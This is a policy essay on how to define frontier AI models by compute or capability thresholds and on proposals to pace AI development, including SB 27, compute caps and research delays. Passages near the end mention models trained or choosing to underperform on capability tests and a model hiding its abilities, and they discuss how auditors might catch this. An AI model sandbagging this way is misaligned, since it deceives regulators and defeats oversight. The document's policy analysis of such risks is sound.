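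Article 3(64) therefore sets a frontier-relative capability threshold, which moves with the best model to date. Read literally, it covers only models that equal the leaders, so the company in third place could claim to be exempt. A looser reading would cover any roughly comparable model, but the definition doesn't specify how far behind the leaders a model can be. A generation test would have to specify that distance, for example 20 points on the ECI.

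The Commission can also amend the thresholds themselves under Article 51(3), for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. It does this by delegated act, a kind of regulation that the Commission writes and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. As of August 2026, the compute threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. California's law requires only an annual reassessment of its definition, and changing the definition would take a new act of the legislature.

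The two reasons Article 51(3) gives for changing the compute threshold can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. The Commission would have to decide whether the threshold is meant to cover models at a certain level of danger or a certain number of leading models.

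### How many models a fixed line will cover

The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that number to the end of 2028, starting from Epoch AI's database of notable models. They first projected that the world's total AI computing would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is a weighted average, with three-quarters of the weight on a forecast of 3.4 based on chip supply and investment, and one-quarter on the historical rate of 6.3.

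Next, they assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of each year's largest took about 90 percent of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

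The forecast for the end of 2028 is between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, with 90 percent confidence. For a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This comparison makes the moving threshold look somewhat better than it should, because the figures for the fixed thresholds are running totals, while the figure for the moving one counts only new models. The next table makes them comparable by subtracting each year's median total from the following year's.

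| New models per year (medians) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 142 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 60 |

On this basis, the moving line covers more new models than the 10^26 line in 2025 and fewer in every year from 2026. Over four years, it covers 60 models instead of 81, a difference that an enforcement agency would hardly find decisive. The reduction is larger compared with the EU's line.

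Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90 percent range. The test uses the same data as the model, so it is easier to pass than a true forecast. The totals for fixed lines are also not direct counts of regulated models. They include some models that will never be sold in the EU or the United States, and they leave out any new regulated models that other companies create by modifying existing ones. The database also omits less prominent models.

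### Why the moving line gives a steady count

The steadiness of the last row follows almost entirely from one assumption. In the data, each tenfold range of model size gets about ten times as much compute as the range below it. If that pattern holds exactly, the number of models in a band just below the largest run is approximately:

N = 2.3w / s

Here w is the width of the band in orders of magnitude, and s is the share of the year's training compute that goes to the largest run. Total compute cancels out, so the industry's growth rate makes no difference. With s at about 16 percent, the middle value Kumar and Manning used, the formula gives 7, 15 and 22 models a year for bands of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. Their full simulation gave medians of 6 to 8, 14 to 16 and 20 to 24.

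The number of models in the tenfold band stays level as long as training compute stays about equally concentrated. If the largest run took only 5 percent of the total, the band would hold about 46 models a year, and if it took half, about 5. This is why the 90 percent range for the band runs from 6 to 35 models. The actual number was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. An agency staffed for 15 models a year could easily get twice as many.

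### The nearest thing to a generation test

Kumar and Manning give the example of a rule under which a regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of each quarter. For the next three months, the rule would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute, including any that set a new record. As with a fixed threshold, a developer that starts and finishes a run within the quarter would know the figure beforehand, but a developer planning a run for next year would have to guess.

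This rule comes closer to a generation test than any other in law or in the scholarship discussed here. It has both a reference model and a multiple, as the ratio rule for training compute does. Article 3(64) has only the reference model, and the fixed thresholds have neither. The rule also sorts models into something like generations, because a record-setting model stays inside the band until another developer trains one more than ten times as large. At the present growth rate of 5 times a year, that tenfold step takes about 17 months.

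But the rule identifies which models are near the frontier, not when the frontier has advanced by a full step. Suppose the largest run is 10^26 FLOP, and developers then set four records, each with twice the compute of the last. The line rises from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The fourth record takes the total increase past tenfold, but the rule does not mark this because the regulator compares each model with the latest record instead of a fixed starting point. A generation test would keep the same reference model until a new model had passed it by the full multiple.

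The rule also depends heavily on the compute used in the largest training run, which outsiders seldom know. If Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP is the record, the threshold is now 9.4 × 10^25, and the rule would not cover a new model with GPT-5's training compute. If that estimate is ten times too high and no other run is larger, the threshold should be 9.4 × 10^24, and the rule would cover such a model. A developer could also raise the threshold for everyone by training one huge, inefficient model, which could free its competitors' more efficient models from regulation.

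Thresholds set relative to the frontier are also open to an objection in principle, because a model's ability to help someone build a weapon does not decline when another company trains a larger model. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between absolute and relative thresholds depends on whether risk comes from the amount of compute itself or from a model's position relative to the frontier. The absolute amount seems much more relevant to known dangers, but position matters more for unknown ones, since the largest models are the most likely to have abilities that nobody has seen before.

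### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, proposes testing, disclosure and outside evaluation for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework adds that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a capability threshold might make sense.

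By October the company had turned these ideas into a draft bill and sent it to a few congressional offices, and Politico published a leaked copy. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft would override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, as Hashim reports, so federal criteria for identifying frontier models would replace the states' criteria.

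David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, immediately objected to the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the start of a post in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but argued that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

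Sacks returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarizes his argument. The proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems. Rich companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones, so a safety law could protect the established laboratories from competition.

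Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large amount. A training run of that size costs about $17 million at $2.50 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the assumptions used earlier for New York's distillation clause. Many start-ups can raise that much, and the price is falling. A law that used this threshold alone would cover many companies that are not plausibly at the frontier.

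But Anthropic's June proposal combines the compute line with a test of company size. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $100 million would be exempt however much compute it used. If the draft bill kept both conditions, Sacks's objection applies only to companies that have already grown large while their models remain well behind the best. Some such companies exist and there will be more, which may be what "eventually" refers to, but that group is still very different from most of Silicon Valley. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a new California bill that likewise pairs a 10^25 line with a spending test.

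### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year" used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities. Many used considerably less. This weakens the other half of Sacks's argument, the claim about where the frontier is. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that links to the statement, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more.

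IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes McCandlish's argument that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53. Its move to 10^25 might burden Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though McCandlish admitted that it cannot know their figures. Disclosing its training compute hurt Anthropic competitively, but he thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

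Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, so the law does not require a transparency report when it is released, even if it is among the most capable models in the world. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another company with equally efficient methods could choose not to.

Both sides can be right about the numbers because they want the threshold to serve different purposes. Anthropic wants it to stay at a constant level of danger. If methods have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year, Tadepalli's central estimate, a developer can now match a 10^26 FLOP model of October 2023 with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. By that reasoning, even 10^25 is slightly high. Sacks wants the threshold to stay near the largest models. At the end of 2023, the largest had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the amount in Biden's order. The same ratio to Astra's estimated compute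 would now put the threshold at about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. One threshold served both purposes tolerably well in 2023, but they now require thresholds more than 300 times apart.

The efficiency estimate is uncertain. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, the first figure would be 3 × 10^25, but the gap would still be about 65-fold. No fixed number can settle such a disagreement, nor would a generation measured in raw compute, because a tenfold rule also follows the largest training runs.

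### Certainty against accuracy

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that everyone knows where it is. An official can apply it without a benchmark or a panel of experts, and a company can tell from its own budget whether it will have duties. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that a developer can also estimate its training compute in advance and that others can verify it afterwards.

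The article also argues for acting on compute before anyone can measure ability, because some abilities appear abruptly even though loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, and larger ones jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a dangerous ability arrived the same way, evaluators might not think to test for it. Critics reply that these jumps come partly from scoring answers as either right or wrong. The article answers that whether an answer is right or wrong is often what matters, which seems correct for a task like writing a working cyberattack.

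There is evidence, however, that scaling up pre-training no longer drives progress as it once did. OpenAI's GPT-5 improved on GPT-4.5 with less compute, and Anthropic has now reached the frontier with models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. The Center for Data Innovation adds that distilled models and reasoning models can be more capable than expected from their training compute. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of a compute threshold.

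The strong version of this claim goes too far. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run yet, so scale is still worth paying for. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on the same day as McCandlish's statement, shows that Anthropic's pre-training loss has also kept falling. Since most of this year's models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, better methods and data probably account for much of the recent decline. More compute still helps any given developer, but it has become a poor way to rank models from different developers.

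That is a serious defect in a threshold meant to identify the most capable models, but a smaller one in a threshold meant to select models for closer review. The law journal article recommends only the second use, as a first filter with a mechanism for updating it. A low threshold makes sense for a filter because missing a model is worse than reviewing one unnecessarily, and a revenue or spending condition can keep the number of companies manageable. The 10^26 laws include such a condition, but their threshold is too high to catch most of the Claude models released in 2026.

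The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would account for progress from any source. But a developer could not be sure whether the definition applied until it had trained and tested the model, and each update would reopen the argument between Anthropic and Sacks about whether to track dangerous capabilities or the field's leaders. Congress would do better to settle that question in the statute and let the agency choose the tests.

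## Proposals to regulate one generation at a time

None of these laws controls when a company may start training its next model. Interest in giving governments that power grew after July 28, 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers.

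The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but thought other parts of the case were less clear. In September, state legislators Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026) urged the companies to negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with outside verification, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

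Any such framework has to specify what makes a developer wait. It could be the size of the next training run, the measured ability of current models, or the passage of time.

### The rolling-thresholds plan

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted on the forum LessWrong, uses size. It would put all frontier companies on one yearly schedule:

1. Companies register their next models in advance, with a forecast of how each will behave and the conditions under which they would halt the run.
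2. On January 1, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies may train the registered models up to the new limit.
3. The regulator treats all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived together, and takes later ones in order of submission.
4. It spends up to six months testing them, and may let outsiders, including competitors, try to provoke unsafe behavior.
5. On December 31, it approves the models that behaved as forecast and showed no sign of misalignment or deception. Companies can then sell them with few restrictions, and alignment researchers get access for a year.
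6. If no model of the new size passes, the next increase waits until one does.
7. Anyone may train models of a size from two to three generations back without oversight.

The shared deadline removes much of the reason to rush, since a company that finishes its run in a month gains nothing over one that takes six. But six months may be too short for the largest runs. If Epoch AI's trends continue, frontier runs will take about nine months around 2027, so a run that began in January would miss the deadline unless the developer used more chips for less time.

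The plan leaves open how to define the size steps and how fast the schedule should move. It mentions operations and parameters as possible units. Parameters would be a poor choice, because Meta greatly increased training compute between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B without adding parameters.

### How large a step could be

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, if the regulator started from the largest existing run and raised the limit tenfold every January, developers would never reach the limit. In the third year, the limit would be 1,000 times the starting size, while the largest run would be 125 times. In the fourth year, the largest run would still be smaller than the third year's limit, so no company would have a model of the new size to submit. The schedule would then pause because developers lacked chips, even though no model had failed a test.

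A threefold limit does hold developers back. The next table assumes that algorithmic efficiency also improves threefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustrative example.

| Yearly increase in the limit | Largest run after three years | Growth in effective compute per year | Effective compute after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 125× | 15× | 3,375× |
| Tenfold | 125× | 15× | 3,375× |
| Threefold | 27× | 9× | 729× |
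| Twofold | 8× | 6× | 216× |
| No increase | 1× | 3× | 27× |

A threefold limit therefore still lets effective compute grow ninefold each year. In orders of magnitude, that is only about a fifth slower than growth with no limit. To hold effective compute to threefold growth, the regulator would have to freeze the size of training runs. Even that might not be enough, because companies could use their spare chips for experiments that improve their methods faster.

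Governments could instead limit effective compute directly, an option raised in *thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an essay on company safety policies. The regulator would then need to know how fast methods are improving. If effective compute could grow only threefold a year, training runs could double in size if methods improve 1.5 times a year, the low end of Tadepalli's range, but companies would have to cut them by 60 percent at the high end, 7.5 times a year.

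The size of the step also determines which models escape oversight. Suppose the limit is 10^27 FLOP, a little above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The size two generations back is then 10^25 FLOP with tenfold steps, or 1.1 × 10^26 with threefold steps. The larger figure would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

The plan also lifts restrictions on all models of a given size, including new ones, so a company could train a new model at that size with the latest methods. If methods improve threefold a year and the limit also rises threefold, that model would have as much effective compute as the largest model approved the year before. Developers would be two generations behind in size but only one in effective compute. A definition based on raw compute therefore seems unsafe for this part of the plan, even if it is tolerable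 for setting the limit.

A reader raised the general problem of algorithmic progress, and the author acknowledged it. The author trusts regulators to control total compute and run agreed tests, but doubts that they could recognize a new algorithmic advance, and notes that algorithms have no natural measure of size. These are fair reasons to prefer compute as a unit, but they don't make the limit more effective.

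### Adjusting research compute to measured ability

Shortly after the July letter, the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers four options that avoid size steps. The simplest is a temporary pause, meant as a stopgap. The second would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to answer outside customers' requests and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

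Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. Officials would then not need to separate safety research from capabilities research, which is often impossible, because a company that used the safety share to improve its models would be paying for results it had to give to its competitors. The group would start this share at about 5 percent and raise it only if the arrangement produced more safety than capability.

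Officials would also test the companies' models, including those used internally, and adjust the percentages based on the results. They might use a general measure such as the ECI or one focused on dangerous abilities. Nobody would have to decide whether a generation has passed, because the percentages can change by any amount.

The adjustments matter because fixed percentages would not keep progress slow for long. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and development in 2025, so a 5 percent share would be a tenfold cut. But its total capacity had grown 4.4-fold in a year. At that rate, its research compute would return to the old level after about 19 months and keep growing as fast as before. The AI Futures Project concedes that constant percentages would add most of the extra time at relatively low levels of capability, when it is less valuable.

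Companies would have reasons to make a model's measured ability look low, for example by training it to underperform on tests of AI research. The group expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the model on such tasks and by using AI to search the company's records for signs that it was deliberately trained to underperform. Companies could also pay an outside firm to generate training data with their models and count that work as serving customers, so the proposal forbids companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

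The fourth option would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. The group thinks this would be the best system if officials ran it well, since companies could respond by choosing a safer design instead of just slowing down. But it depends heavily on the assessors' judgment, and a hostile government could abuse it more easily than a compute rule.

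### Waiting before a new model joins AI research

The AI Futures Project's third option would let companies train new models but delay their use in AI research. The project's best guess is that companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this research. Another version would replace the delay with a capability limit, set as a maximum ECI score for the models used.

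Anthropic has adopted a much shorter delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable but wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company could lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for legislation.

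The last two columns give a rough estimate of the effect of these waits, based on METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. They compare the time horizon of the newest model with that of the newest model a company could use for research.

| Wait | Source | Gap at the present pace | Gap if progress becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's own practice | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | 1.5× to 1.8× | 2.1× to 3.1× |
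| 9 months | AI Futures Project | 5.7× | 32× |

A fixed delay has more effect when progress is faster. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose the rule, because they would expect it to change little.

The total length of a delay can depend on how a company counts its models. Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is far too short, and imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Delaying each by 14 days would add only 12 weeks. A company that made the same progress in three larger steps would wait six weeks. Anthropic also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and a model that only equals the best might not count.

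### California's SB 27

A California bill would make the largest developers wait before using a new model in frontier research, and would limit the share of compute they spend on that research. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27), on December 7, 2026. The length of the wait and the compute limit are both left blank. During the wait, a company could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work.

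The delay runs from the last change to the model's weights (its parameters). This addresses the concern of a reader of the AI Futures Project's August post, who thought it would be hard to say when training ends. Post-training also changes the weights, so a model like DeepSeek-R1 would start a new waiting period. The rule would not cover progress that doesn't change the weights, such as better tools or more inference compute.

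A small update would restart the waiting period, so a company would probably keep a copy for research and update only the public version. That seems harmless if the copy stays unchanged. But if models eventually learn continuously while in use, their waiting period would never end. Lawmakers would then have to define how large a change must be to restart it, which is much the same problem as defining a generation.

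Lifland and colleagues support the bill but want to remove or revise its exemption for models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP. They think a newly trained model below that threshold can probably already outperform the older, larger models that a delay of several months would allow. A developer could then do its research with a small new model and hardly slow down. They also worry that a start-up could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without any delay, and that the results would get back to the developer.

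The bill would give California's Office of Emergency Services further powers from July 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that these could include limiting how fast capabilities advance and even setting absolute limits on them. He endorses the bill, although he would have considered such a law too risky a year earlier. He also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of the bill but is uneasy about limits on the share of compute.

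### The cost of a wrong measurement

| Trigger | What officials must establish | Progress made with little compute |
|---|---|---|
| Size step | The compute of each planned run | Missed |
| Capability level | The abilities of released and internal models | Counted if the tests cover it |
| Calendar delay | The date of the last change to the weights, and how the company uses the model | Counted, unless the law exempts small models |

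Errors in counting compute do the most damage under a size limit. Different counting rules can give totals for the same model that differ by a factor of nine, which equals two years of increases if the limit triples each year. If a developer underreports its compute, it can train a much larger model than the regulator intended, and the regulator may not find out until the model exists. The rolling-thresholds plan relies on a compute threshold more heavily than *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends, because it uses the threshold to decide which runs are legal and not just as a first filter.

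A capability score can be wrong too, but officials can correct a percentage at the next measurement. Two published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 differ by two points on the ECI, which is less than two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. An error of that size would make officials tighten the rules a little early or late. A model that hides its abilities would be much worse, because every measurement would be too low and officials would see no reason to act.

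Under a calendar delay, a three-day error in dating the end of training makes the delay three days too long or too short. Deciding what counts as AI research is harder. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug, auditors have to work out whether the code is for a customer's product or the next training run. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with practice, and would prefer to allow exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring if those exceptions don't make the rule too easy to evade.

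The delay looks like the most reliable of the three triggers for slowing down AI that improves itself, but it does not limit how powerful the next model can be. A company could use older models and human researchers to prepare a run ten times as large as its last one, and only a size limit would stop it from starting. A delay also keeps new models out of the company's research while their abilities accumulate. The reader of the AI Futures Project's post who thought it would be hard to say when training ends also worried that this would leave developers with too little real-world evidence about whether those models were aligned.

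### Whether a delay could become permanent

One reader of the rolling-thresholds plan expected the regulator to impose an indefinite pause as AI approached superintelligence, because every model would be at least somewhat dangerous by then. The plan tries to prevent this by announcing the schedule in advance and setting a precedent that regulators approve models. Its author also argues that a model can at worst be delayed, because the regulator must free every model after two generations.

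The last reply fails in the case the reader feared, where the regulator rejects every model of the current size. The limit rises only after one of them passes, so no new generation begins and the rejected models never become two generations old. The rule therefore protects a company only when the regulator approves its competitors' models. A deadline in years would fix this, but it would also release models that had failed for good reason.

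A waiting period is harder to turn into a halt than compute percentages are, because it ends on a known date without anyone's approval. Officials could keep compute percentages strict indefinitely.

Some people favor a long halt. Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have them resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

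### Rivals abroad and legal authority

The rolling-thresholds plan predicts that foreign companies will comply because they want to sell in the United States, much as drug companies seek approval from American regulators. The US government could also restrict chip exports to countries that refused to comply. The comparison with drugs is weaker for open-weight models, since a developer can publish one without selling it. A size limit would also do little about efficient competitors. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the estimate for Astra, so V4-Pro would still be legal if China adopted the same limit.

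Readers told the AI Futures Project that its proposals would let China take the lead. The group replied that the United States is four to eight months ahead and that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Part of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, so a domestic slowdown would slow China as well. If China came close to overtaking it, the United States could speed up again. This makes a good case for a temporary slowdown, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an international agreement.

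The AI Futures Project also believes that the US government could impose pacing now with almost no preparation. A reader who knows the legislative process in detail disagreed because no existing statute mentions compute allocation or capability limits, and estimated that a new law and its regulations would take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

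California could act sooner, but Congress could override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a federal discussion draft that would block state laws regulating AI model development for three years. SB 27's research cap and delay would begin on April 1, 2027, but independent checks of the companies' compute reports would not start until October 2028. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit them itself during those 18 months.
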